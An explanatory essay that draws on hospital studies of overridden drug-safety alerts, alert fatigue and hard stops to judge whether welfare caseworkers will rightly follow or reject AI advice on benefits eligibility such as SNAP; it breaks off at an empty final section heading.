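# Overridden clinical alerts as a guide to whether benefits caseworkers will act on AI eligibility advice

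## Advice, overrides and the two ways of going wrong

Welfare agencies have begun to give their staff AI tools that advise on who qualifies for benefits. An agency that buys one needs to know whether its staff will follow the advice, and whether they should, since the tool will sometimes be wrong. Evidence from benefits offices is thin because the tools are new. Hospitals, though, have given doctors computer advice for decades, and researchers have counted how often doctors go against it. Those counts are the obvious starting point for forecasting what caseworkers will do, but they are easy to misread, mostly by treating every rejection of advice as a failure.

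The hospital software is called clinical decision support. PSNet's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer on a US government patient-safety site, defines it broadly as any system meant to improve decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Here it means, more narrowly, software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient during care. Its most familiar form is the alert, a warning the user did not ask for. For example, a doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, and a box appears on the screen. (If the doctor must respond to the box before carrying on, the alert is "interruptive".) The doctor can cancel the order or go ahead anyway, which is called an override. The click is the same whether the doctor read the box and judged the drug worth the risk or never read it.

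### What the advice is about

In a benefits office, the advice concerns money and rules. The largest US example is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which states run under federal rules to help people buy food. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to SNAP, lists what goes into a decision: income and proof of it, deductions, asset limits, the definition of the household, and work requirements. An eligibility worker (the government employee who decides the case) has to settle who counts as part of the household, check the stated income against documents such as pay stubs, subtract allowable expenses, and calculate the monthly benefit. If something is unclear, the worker can ask for more documents.

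One fact about the applicant can reverse the answer. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbot help for caseworkers, gives the example of a client who wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The deduction is valid for an older client on Social Security but not for a working-age client with no disability. The caseworkers in the study work for nonprofits and help people apply for many programmes, but they do not decide cases. Here, "caseworker" covers both these staff and those who decide cases.

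Other programmes leave more to judgement. To decide an unemployment claim, an adjudicator checks whether the person earned enough and whether they lost the job through no fault of their own. If the former employer's account differs from the claimant's, the adjudicator has to question one or both of them.

AI advice reaches these workers as an answer, a draft or a flag.

An answer is a reply to a question about a rule or a client, usually from a chatbot. Gosciak and colleagues studied this form of advice among nonprofit caseworkers. GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Code for America and the AI company Anthropic are developing a similar tool to help government eligibility workers interpret SNAP rules. Overriding an answer may leave no record, because a worker can read the reply and do something else without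 clicking anything.

A draft is text for the worker to edit. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe a drafting tool they built for unemployment adjudicators in Colorado. The software suggests topics to follow up, the adjudicator picks among them, and the software then writes questions for the claimant or the employer. The adjudicator can reword, delete or add questions, so following a draft is a matter of degree. Someone who keeps seven questions out of ten and rewrites two of those has partly followed the draft and partly overridden it. A researcher who wants an override rate has to decide how much change counts as an override.

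A flag is a machine-generated notice that a case may contain a particular error, and it is the closest equivalent to a hospital alert. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a design for SNAP in which a caseworker first reaches a preliminary decision. A language model then compares the documents in the file with the caseworker's entries and calculations, and shows any mismatch to an experienced reviewer with the information needed to check it. If the reviewer confirms the error, the case goes back to the caseworker to correct. If not, the reviewer dismisses the flag, which is an override in the ordinary sense.

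How the office arranges the work also matters. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on human oversight of AI in public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) distinguish two arrangements. In one, a person looks at a finished output and keeps or changes it. In the other, the person decides the case and uses the output as one input among several. Overrides are easy to count in the first arrangement, but in the second it can be hard to tell whether the advice had any effect.

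General-purpose models still make many mistakes on SNAP. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests them on questions from people who want or receive benefits, and grades the replies against criteria checked by policy experts. As of 12 October 2026, the best score was 76.93%, from a model that could search the web and ask follow-up questions. In the June study behind the benchmark, the models averaged about 55% on questions about income and about the same on household composition, both of which are central to eligibility decisions. Some failures involved local office procedures that no public document describes, so a tool with access to an agency's own manuals could well do better. Even so, staff using such a tool would probably see wrong advice regularly.

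### Four outcomes

If advice can be right or wrong, and the worker can follow or override it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Worker follows | Worker overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | Success | Under-reliance |
| **Advice wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate override |

Under-reliance means not following correct advice, while over-reliance means following wrong advice and is also called automation bias when the advice comes from a machine. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban use a slightly stricter definition of automation bias, borrowed from earlier research, in which the person trusts the algorithm despite "warning signals" from elsewhere. The stricter definition matters for blame, because a worker who had no way to spot the error was hardly careless, even though the applicant still gets the wrong benefit.

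The clinical source of the grid is a framework that Allison McCoy, a biomedical informatics researcher at Vanderbilt University, and colleagues wrote for interruptive drug-safety alerts. Expert reviewers read the patient's record afterwards and judge separately whether the alert was appropriate for that patient and whether the clinician's response was appropriate, given how necessary and urgent a response was. The four cells are called successes, justifiable overrides, provider non-adherence (under-reliance) and unintended adverse consequences (over-reliance).

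McCoy's group tried the framework on alerts about patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that makes some drugs dangerous. According to HealthExec's *JAMIA*, a trade-press summary of the paper, reviewers judged 391 of 487 alerts appropriate, and doctors at first overrode 400 of the 487. Doctors must therefore have overridden at least 304 appropriate alerts, even if they also overrode all 96 inappropriate ones. Yet the reviewers found fault with only 82 responses. Timing is probably part of the explanation. Doctors changed or stopped 228 of the drugs within 24 hours, so many of them seem to have closed the alert and dealt with the problem later.

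A log of clicks can understate overrides as well as overstate them. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, applied McCoy's grid to 382 alerts from a Seoul emergency department. The computer log showed doctors complying with 182 of them. Reviewers then read the patients' records and found that many of these doctors had dropped the order but placed it again within 48 hours. After the review, no more than 27 of the 382 alerts counted as followed. Anyone comparing two published rates should therefore first check what each study counted.

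Expert judgement is also a little unreliable. McCoy's reviewers initially agreed with one another on 85% of the alerts and 78% of the responses, and agreement on the responses in Seoul was only fair. "Right" and "wrong" in the grid are the judgements of a panel that had time to think.

### Why an override rate says little

Suppose two benefits offices each receive 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong.

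| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 585 (65%) | 540 (60%) |
| Right advice overridden | 315 | 360 |
| Wrong advice followed | 15 (15%) | 60 (60%) |
| Wrong advice overridden | 85 | 40 |
| **Total overridden** | **400** | **400** |

Both offices have an override rate of 40%, but office B acts on four times as many errors, a difference that a manager couldn't see from the override rate alone. Staff in office B follow 60% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, which is no better than choosing at random. Staff in office A can tell right advice from wrong at least some of the time.

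A little algebra shows where the information goes missing. Let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *r* the share of right advice that staff follow, and *w* the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then:

override rate = 1 − [*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*]

That is one equation with three unknowns. Even if the agency knew that *p* was 90%, an override rate of 40% would put *r* between 56% and 67%, but *w* could be anything from zero to 100%. When most advice is right, the override rate mainly measures how staff treat right advice.

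In this example, an office that followed every piece of advice would make 100 mistakes, all from over-reliance. If overriding right advice always leads to a wrong decision, office A makes 330 mistakes and office B makes 420. This difference in raw counts is a serious argument for pushing staff to trust a good tool, and under-reliance deserves as much attention as the more notorious problem of over-reliance.

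But the raw count treats all mistakes as equal, and a wrongful denial of food assistance is much worse than a clumsy question left in a draft. It also takes the 90% for granted. Vals AI found that models tended to score lower on questions about recent changes in SNAP rules, so a tool's accuracy could drop when the law changes, and an office that has stopped checking would be slow to notice. (Overriding wrong advice does not guarantee a right decision either, since the worker may replace one error with another.)

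The situation is very different when most of the advice is wrong, as it often is with hospital alerts. The relevant measure is precision, the share of alerts or flags that point to a real problem. If only 10 alerts in 100 deserve action, a doctor who acts on exactly those 10 overrides 90% of the alerts and makes no mistakes. A doctor who acts on 10 worthless alerts and dismisses all 10 real ones has the same override rate.

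The low precision in this example is plausible. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) describes the vast majority of alerts from drug-ordering systems as clinically inconsequential, and says that clinicians should ignore them in most cases. People who see too many such alerts may also stop responding to the important ones, a problem known as alert fatigue.

The Seoul study comes close to a real version of the example. Park and colleagues judged only 28 of the 382 alerts clinically relevant, a precision of 7.3%. Doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts, and the reviewers considered 92.4% of all responses appropriate. That sounds reassuring until one looks at the relevant alerts separately: doctors followed 13 and overrode 15. The good overall score came almost entirely from 340 correct dismissals of alerts that should not have appeared. (The researchers deliberately sampled alert types that doctors often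 overrode, so the figures do not describe the hospital's alerts in general.)

A 90% override rate that could be faultless in the hospital would be a serious failure in a benefits office whose flags have a precision of 80%. Out of 100 flags, 80 would point to real errors, so reviewers who dismissed 90 flags would let through at least 70 of those errors. Chohlas-Wood assumed the 80% figure for a simulation, and the precision of a working system could be quite different. Until an agency measures its own system's precision, nobody can say whether its staff dismiss too many flags or too few.

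Even a complete grid covers only the advice a tool gives. Chohlas-Wood points out that a model reading the case file cannot flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned. If a reviewer assumes that a file without flags has no errors, the error remains even though nobody followed or overrode any advice.

To judge how people handle advice, we therefore need to know how often the advice was right in each setting, how often people followed it when it was right, and how often they followed it when it was wrong. In the Seoul sample these figures were 7%, 46% and about 2%. They are hard to obtain because someone has to establish the right answer independently of what the worker did. Hospitals do this by having experts reread records. Gosciak and colleagues ran an experiment, showing caseworkers suggestions that the researchers already knew to be correct or incorrect.

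## Drug-safety alerts: how often doctors override them and how often they are right to

A drug-safety alert starts with a rule that checks each new order against the patient's record. *A cross-sectional observational study of high override rates of drug allergy alerts* (Slight, Beeler and colleagues, 2016) describes the allergy rule in use between 2009 and 2011 at Brigham and Women's Hospital, a 793-bed teaching hospital in Boston. The software compared the ordered drug with the patient's allergy list. A match was "definite" if the drug was identical to one on the list, "probable" if it was from the same family, such as amoxicillin for a penicillin allergy, and "possible" if it was from a related family that might set off the same reaction.

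Any of these brought up a box showing the type of match and the possible reaction, such as hives or anaphylaxis (a sudden and sometimes fatal allergic reaction). Hospital doctors had to either cancel the order or type a reason for keeping it. Doctors in the associated clinics chose their reason from a menu: the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, the risk of a cross-reaction was low and the doctor would monitor, there was no reasonable alternative, or "other". They could also remove the allergy from the record.

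Over the three years, the hospital's doctors saw 131,615 allergy alerts and overrode 81.9% of them. In 57% of the overrides, the doctor wrote that the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. Another 17% of the reasons amounted to "physician aware" and 3% to "OK", from which a reviewer can't tell whether the doctor read the alert. Doctors indicated in only 2% of alerts that the patient didn't have the allergy, so the same alert presumably appeared again at the next order.

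### Nanji's two studies

Karen Nanji, a co-author of that paper, and colleagues studied other drug alerts as well as allergy alerts at the same hospital, also over three years. Clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the study, *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019). The override rate was 73.3% for alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate orders combined. The researchers considered about 60% of overrides appropriate.

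Nanji's group had earlier studied prescribing in outpatient clinics. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, a short summary of that study, reports 157,483 alerts on about two million medication orders. Doctors overrode 52.6% of the alerts, and reviewers of a sample considered 53% of the overrides appropriate. By these figures, for every 100 alerts, doctors accepted about 47, rightly overrode about 28 and wrongly overrode about 25.

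Both averages hide enormous differences between types of alert. The table gives Nanji's results, partly as Poly and colleagues (2020) tabulate them in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies. (A formulary alert proposes a substitute from the list of drugs the institution prefers. Kidney and age alerts suggest a change because of the patient's kidney function or age.)

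| Type of alert | Clinics: override rate | Clinics: appropriate share of overrides | Hospital: appropriate share of overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 98% |
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 96.5% |
| Formulary | 85.0% | 57% | 82.5% |
| Interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 62% |
| Age | 79.0% | 39% | 26.4% |
| Kidney | 78.0% | 12% | 2.2% |

Clinic doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, yet reviewers agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney ones. That comes to about 6 wrong overrides per 100 allergy alerts and 69 per 100 kidney alerts. The data behind each rule may partly explain the difference. Slight and colleagues point out that an allergy alert depends heavily on what the patient remembers, whereas some other alerts rely on laboratory results.

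It is unclear how far these verdicts can be trusted. In the hospital study, a physician and a pharmacist applied criteria based on guidelines and earlier research, and they agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.96, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But reviewers can agree closely even when their criteria are doubtful. For new allergy orders, Slight and colleagues accepted an override if the patient's chart supported the doctor's stated reason. For renewals, they checked that the patient had no history of reacting to the drug and had come to no harm after the order, so they could have accepted a careless override because the patient happened to be unharmed.

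The figure of 12% for interactions in the clinics looks especially unreliable. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), a study of interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals, covers the same three years and reports almost the same override rate, 60%, but its reviewers considered 68.2% of overrides appropriate. Their 496 cases came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, which one would expect to lower that percentage. The two groups of experts seem to have looked at overlapping sets of alerts, yet their results differ by more than 50 percentage points, probably in large part because they used different criteria.

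Nanji's reviewers also examined only the overrides. Clinic doctors accepted 47% of alerts, and some of those alerts may have been bad advice, which these studies could not have detected.

### Why published rates vary so much

Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues found a range of 55% to 98% in 34 studies of drug interaction alerts alone (*Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*). Much of this variation reflects how overrides were counted rather than how careful the hospitals were.

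The 46.2% at the bottom of the first range comes from Nanji's hospital study, where the override rate for allergy, interaction and duplicate alerts was 73.3%. The lower figure presumably covers every type of alert. The bottom of the second range is even odder. Villa Zapata and colleagues list two outpatient studies from Massachusetts, each with 24,849 alerts over 36 months. These are almost certainly the same alerts, yet doctors overrode 60% of them in one study and 55% in the other.

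The studies vary in size and setting too. The smallest in that review covered 85 alerts, and the largest covered more than three million at ten US sites, where doctors overrode 91%. Hospitals differ in which interactions they think worth a warning, and experts disagree about which ones are serious. Studies also differ in how the alert appeared on screen and in what they counted as an override. Villa Zapata and colleagues doubt that the override rate is a good measure of a system's quality. They suggest counting the alerts linked to reports of actual harm, though they admit the data would be hard to get.

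The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate varies even more. In Poly's review, it ranged from 29.4% to 100% overall and from zero to 84% for drug interactions. The zero comes from a study by Rehr and colleagues that examined only 15 interaction overrides, so it is very weak evidence.

### A hospital that overrides almost everything

Near-total override rates still occur. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, analysed every allergy alert that prescribers received at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 alerts, which covered 9,111 patients, or about 11 alerts per patient.

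Most of the alerts had a weak basis. Only 9.7% involved a drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest involved a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy. The recorded reactions were often mild. Itching and rash were the most common, followed by nausea and vomiting, which are usually side effects rather than allergies. In 70% of cases, the hospital had already given the patient the drug that triggered the alert. In 52% of all cases, it had done so after the allergy was recorded, but the alert rule did not take this into account.

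Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts, on the presumption that these patients tolerate the drug. This is plausible but slightly circular. Where doctors override 99% of warnings, an earlier dose may only show that somebody dismissed an earlier warning, and a record of that dose does not show that the patient tolerated it.

The override rate also barely changed with the severity of the recorded reaction or the closeness of the drug match. It was 98.5% when the reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it was not. For exact matches it was 98.7%, about the same as for relatives of the recorded drug. If doctors had been separating good alerts from bad, we would expect them to override noticeably fewer alerts for dangerous reactions and exact matches. Alerts that mentioned anaphylaxis did stand out a little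 in Boston, where hospital doctors overrode 70.9% of them, compared with 81.9% of all allergy alerts. Physicians in Alabama told the researchers informally that they often anticipate these alerts and select a meaningless reason, such as the default. So even if the great majority of the overrides were right, some doctors were probably making them out of habit, and would dismiss the rare alert that mattered in the same way.

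### Harm after a wrong override

Only five of the 23 studies in Poly's review examined whether patients were harmed, and all five found more adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine) associated with inappropriate overrides. The most informative is by Wong and colleagues, who followed patients in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in 2016 and 2017. Two pharmacists assessed 2,448 overrides and considered 81.6% appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know those verdicts, then judged whether the drug had injured the patient.

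They found 16.5 definite or possible adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override. The reviewers' verdicts evidently reflected a real difference in risk, although the association partly follows from the criteria they used. One criterion was the patient's heart tracing before the drug, and patients with an abnormal tracing are more likely to come to harm anyway.

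Wong's team found only 56 adverse events, four of which were definitely due to the drug. Many of the rest were changes on a heart tracing that signal a risk of dangerous rhythms. One patient, whose tracing was already abnormal on admission, had a cardiac arrest after a doctor overrode an interaction alert, and died a few days later. The reviewers thought a link was possible. Another study, which Villa Zapata and colleagues cite, found a smaller difference, with adverse events after 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones.

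The alerts can still be useful. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review for AHRQ, the US health-quality agency, found moderately strong evidence that such systems reduce medication errors and weaker evidence that they prevent injuries. The evidence on benefits and the evidence on harms come mostly from different studies, so the net effect is hard to estimate.

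### Alerts that doctors follow more often

Doctors accept some alerts much more often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) examines warnings based on genetic tests at Sanford Health, a health system in the American Midwest. Some people carry variants of a gene called CYP2C9 that slow the breakdown of common painkillers such as ibuprofen, so the drug can build up in the blood. When a doctor ordered one of these painkillers for such a patient, an alert explained the problem and offered naproxen instead. Doctors accepted 62.6% of 2,361 alerts.

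Override rates again varied widely. Emergency doctors overrode 4% of the alerts, doctors in family and internal medicine 52%, and rheumatologists 57%. The patient's history mattered most. Doctors accepted 96.1% of alerts for patients who had never had one of these painkillers, but only 25.1% if the last prescription was less than 409 days old. A doctor renewing a prescription has some evidence that the patient tolerates the drug, so many of these overrides may have been sensible. But that evidence is weaker than it would be for an allergy, because the serious side effects of these painkillers include stomach bleeding after long use at high doses. Massmann and colleagues did not assess whether the overrides were appropriate.

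Acceptance rates call for as much scepticism as override rates. The Sanford alert removed the painkiller by default, so a doctor who clicked through without reading would have been counted as accepting the advice, while in many other systems the same click counts as an override. When the painkiller was the patient's first, 81% of the responses removed it and ordered nothing in its place. The alert may have made doctors reconsider whether the patient needed a painkiller at all, as the researchers suggest, or some doctors may have chosen the easiest way to close it.

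Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, describe the opposite case, an alert that seems to have worked even though doctors often overrode it. It appeared when a primary care doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure, and it proposed a ready-made order to start or increase a medicine. Doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts and put off another 14.6% until the next visit. Their most common reasons were that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient, all of which are reasonable before prescribing. The alert came too early, in one case before the doctor had met the patient.

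But this was a randomised trial, with a comparison group of doctors who never saw the alert. Doctors who saw it placed orders in line with its advice more often (49.9% against 34.6%), and their patients' blood pressure fell by more. Many apparently closed the alert box and acted on the advice later, outside it. In a few other cases, a doctor seems to have signed the ready-made order by mistake, which the log would have counted as following the advice. One patient wrote in to ask about a medicine on their list that they had never taken.

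### Mostly the alert, partly the doctor

In these studies, override rates mainly reflect the quality of the alerts and, to a lesser extent, the attention of the doctors. The best evidence comes from a software change at Brigham and Women's. Nanji's data came from a system that the hospital had built itself, with kidney alerts tailored to be as specific as possible. In 2015 the hospital moved to a commercial system without that tailoring, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. In intensive care, the override rate for kidney alerts rose from 74.4% to 97.1%, but the share of those overrides that reviewers judged appropriate also rose, from 27% to 87.5%. Half of the kidney overrides that Wong's team studied concerned electrolytes such as potassium. The old system had no such alerts, and the researchers considered them clinically insignificant.

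Many other hospitals have made a similar move. AHRQ notes that the successful early systems were mostly home-made and fitted to local patients, while those in use today come largely from vendors and are less tailored. AHRQ PSNet cautions that Nanji's results may not carry over to newer systems for this reason. (Not every shift between the two systems is easy to interpret. The override rate for age alerts in intensive care fell from 87.1% to 2.3%, a swing so large that a change in what the software displayed or logged seems as likely an explanation as a change in the doctors.)

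The doctors themselves are a smaller part of the explanation. Reviewers thought that nearly three quarters of the overrides of the older, better-targeted kidney alerts in intensive care were wrong, and poor alerts cannot explain those. At Sanford Health, primary care doctors still had 2.7 times the odds of overriding after Massmann and colleagues adjusted for the patient's earlier prescriptions and test result. Something about the doctors or their working conditions made them more likely to dismiss the same advice.

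## Alert fatigue: what causes it and what reduces it

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for why doctors dismiss good advice along with bad. The term covers two processes, overload and learned dismissal. An overloaded doctor, with ten minutes for a patient and five alerts on the screen, has no time to think about each one. In learned dismissal, a doctor who has closed the same kind of alert two hundred times without regretting it expects the next one to be worthless too, and closes it even when there is time to read it.

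Lighter caseloads should ease overload but would do little about learned dismissal, which should fade only if a larger share of alerts are worth reading. Learned dismissal is also fairly rational. When 7% of alerts deserve action, as in the Seoul emergency department, dismissing the next one is usually right, but patients can be harmed when the dismissed alert is one of the few that matter.

### A test in New York clinics

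*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) looked for the causes of alert fatigue in the records of 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of primary care centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as a flu vaccination, and 326,000 alerts about drug allergies and interactions. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts, so most of the useful findings concern reminders.

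The researchers measured workload by the number of patients and visits each clinician had in a year. They could not review a million alerts to find the useless ones, so they used repeats as a proxy. An alert counted as a repeat if the clinician had already received it for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats. The table compares clinicians above and below the median on each measure.

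| Measure (median) | Reminders accepted, clinicians above median | Reminders accepted, clinicians below median |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per year (790) | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Visits per year (1,357) | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| Reminders per visit (3.2) | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats (26.2%) | 17.0% | 25.4% |

Workload made no difference to acceptance, but the number of reminders and the share that were repeats made a large difference. After adjustment for the other measures, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, and each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats with a 10% lower rate. Repeats had a similar effect on drug alerts, but clinicians accepted so few of those that the adjusted result could be due to chance.

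Ancker and colleagues interpret these results as support for overload because they count useless alerts as a form of it. The effect of repeated alerts fits learned dismissal at least as well, and the researchers mention a known tendency for people to match their response to how often a signal has been useful in the past.

The finding on workload is weaker than it looks. The number of patients seen per year mostly reflects whether staff work full-time or part-time, and a part-time doctor can be just as rushed on the days they work. The researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions, so the finding does not rule out overload in the moment. They cite a chart review of interaction alerts for warfarin, a blood thinner, in which the number of minor alerts arriving at the same time was the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides.

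Cause and effect could also run the other way. A reminder about a vaccination presumably stops once the patient has had it and comes back if the clinician overrides it. Clinicians who override a lot would then get more repeats, and more reminders per visit, whether or not they were fatigued. When a reminder came back for the same patient, clinicians overrode it 88% of the time if they had overridden it at first and 52% of the time if they had accepted it. Repeat overrides probably reflect both habit and good sense, since a patient who refused a vaccine in October may well refuse it in November.

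Ancker's team also checked whether clinicians respond less to an alert the longer it has been in use. They followed six newly launched reminders month by month, and response peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients. Many of those patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. This is modest evidence against a decline over time, because the clinicians already received more than 4,000 reminders a year and may have had little enthusiasm for new ones from the start. In an earlier trial that the paper cites, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

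AHRQ PSNet's *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), a short notice about the paper, reports that overrides were unrelated to "repeated exposure to the same alert". This fairly describes the results for the six new reminders, but readers could easily think it also covers repeats for the same patient, where the paper found the opposite.

### A diagnosis that nobody has defined

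Alert fatigue is hard to test for because researchers have rarely said how they would recognise it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for explicit criteria for identifying it. Only one review had any, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy, which makes the claim that too many alerts cause fatigue circular. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, also found no consistent measure.

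The common claim that fatigue causes overrides is mostly untested. It is also often circular. Hospital staff see a high override rate, conclude that doctors are fatigued, and then cite fatigue to explain the rate. The same rate could come from attentive doctors correctly rejecting bad advice, and only three of the 22 reviews reported how many overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences. The definition is sensible, but nobody has yet validated it, and most of the studies in the previous section could not have applied it because they had no baseline. A benefits agency with a new tool is better placed because it can record responses from the first day.

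The same researchers suggest a rougher check for fatigue. Doctors with alert fatigue should dismiss all types of alert at similar rates, because they have stopped telling them apart. Doctors at the outpatient clinics in Nanji's study don't fit this pattern, because they overrode some types of alert far more often than others. When they wrongly dismissed interaction alerts, they may have underestimated the danger, in which case making the warnings clearer would help more than showing fewer of them. The pattern at the Alabama hospital, where the severity of the reaction barely affected the override rate, looks much more like fatigue. Even that isn't proof, because uniformly poor alerts would produce the same pattern.

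Asking clinicians whether they feel fatigued can be misleading, because those who have learned to dismiss alerts completely may not be bothered by them. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff described less fatigue from useless alerts. One said the hospital's alerts were ineffective and nobody relied on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

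### Removing and repairing bad alerts

The most direct remedy is to remove alerts that almost everybody overrides, and a few alerts can account for much of the problem. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts, excluding drug allergy and interaction alerts, at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, during the first half of 2023. Eleven of the 1,500 produced nearly half of all overrides.

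The worst alert at Mayo reminded doctors to verify the medicines a patient had been taking at home. It interrupted staff 303,166 times in six months, and they overrode it 99% of the time. Pharmacists and doctors share that job at Mayo, and the alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the record before the pharmacist had finished. A suicide-risk alert for nurses relied on old entries, such as depression, in the patient's problem list, when it should have used the reason for admission. Four of the eight alerts with consistently high volumes existed mainly to satisfy regulations, so the hospital could not simply drop them.

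A good alert can also become less useful when working practice changes, even if the software stays the same. Alerts about missing infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023, around the time that Mayo ended universal masking, and a technical team found no fault in their logic.

Al Wahsh and colleagues explain what causes alert fatigue better than what reduces it. Ancker's paper cites a measured effect from a children's hospital, where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that the pharmacists paid more attention to alerts. Suppose they had received 100 alerts, overridden 93 and accepted 7. If the hospital removed 50 of the overridden alerts and the pharmacists responded to the rest as before, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%.

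Removing those 50 alerts would still be worthwhile, because each one took a little time and achieved nothing. But to show that removing them had made people more attentive, a hospital would need to find that people acted on a greater number of the alerts that mattered, not just a larger share of those that remained.

### Ranking alerts and choosing who sees them

A gentler option is to rank alerts by severity, interrupt people only for the serious ones, and show the rest quietly or not at all. The gains in acceptance can be small. In one evaluation, eliminating drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity raised the share of alerted orders on which doctors accepted the advice by 2.1 percentage points to 7.4%, a relative increase of about 40%.

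Clinicians may also not read passive alerts, which don't interrupt their work. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found support from randomised trials only for interruptive alerts. All the studies of passive alerts in the review reported positive results, but none was randomised. A hospital that changes an alert from interruptive to passive removes a known nuisance, but the benefit of the passive alert is uncertain.

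Sending alerts to the right person is the most obvious remedy, but its effects have been measured the least. Several of Mayo's worst alerts reached someone who could not act on them at that moment. One, about the emergency department's place on the patient's treatment team, interrupted outpatient staff who had only opened the record. The clinician's role may also affect how they respond. In New York, nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts at more than four times the rate of doctors after adjustment, possibly because they have less training in pharmacology. But both groups accepted very few alerts (0.9% against 0.2%), and the researchers did not check which group was right more often.

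### Hard stops

A hard stop is an alert that the user cannot override, or can override only with someone else's permission. Strom and colleagues tested a near hard stop in a randomised trial that began in August 2006 at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. The alert was for doctors who ordered the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient on warfarin, or warfarin for a patient on the antibiotic. The antibiotic can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause serious bleeding. With this kind of near hard stop, a doctor who still wants both drugs has to take an extra step, usually calling the pharmacy.

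According to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, the trial assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to either the new hard-stop alert or the existing arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened. Their prescriptions set off 342 alerts. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. Clinicians responded as desired to 57.2% of alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% in the comparison group, a far larger effect than any of the other remedies had.

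After six months, the university's ethics board ended the trial because treatment had been delayed for four patients in the hard-stop group. That group had received only some of the 342 alerts, so there was more than one delay for every hundred alerts it received. The outcome measure would not have revealed the problem, because it counted an alert as a success if the doctor did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes, even when the patient needed it.

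*The Effect of Computerized Alerts* cites the trial as a warning about unintended consequences. The trial also suggests that a hard stop could be justified only if the advice is right nearly every time or someone who can lift the block is quick to reach. With a precision of 80%, a soft alert wastes some time on the other 20% of alerts, whereas a hard stop would block correct decisions in those cases.

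### A language model that interrupts only for serious problems

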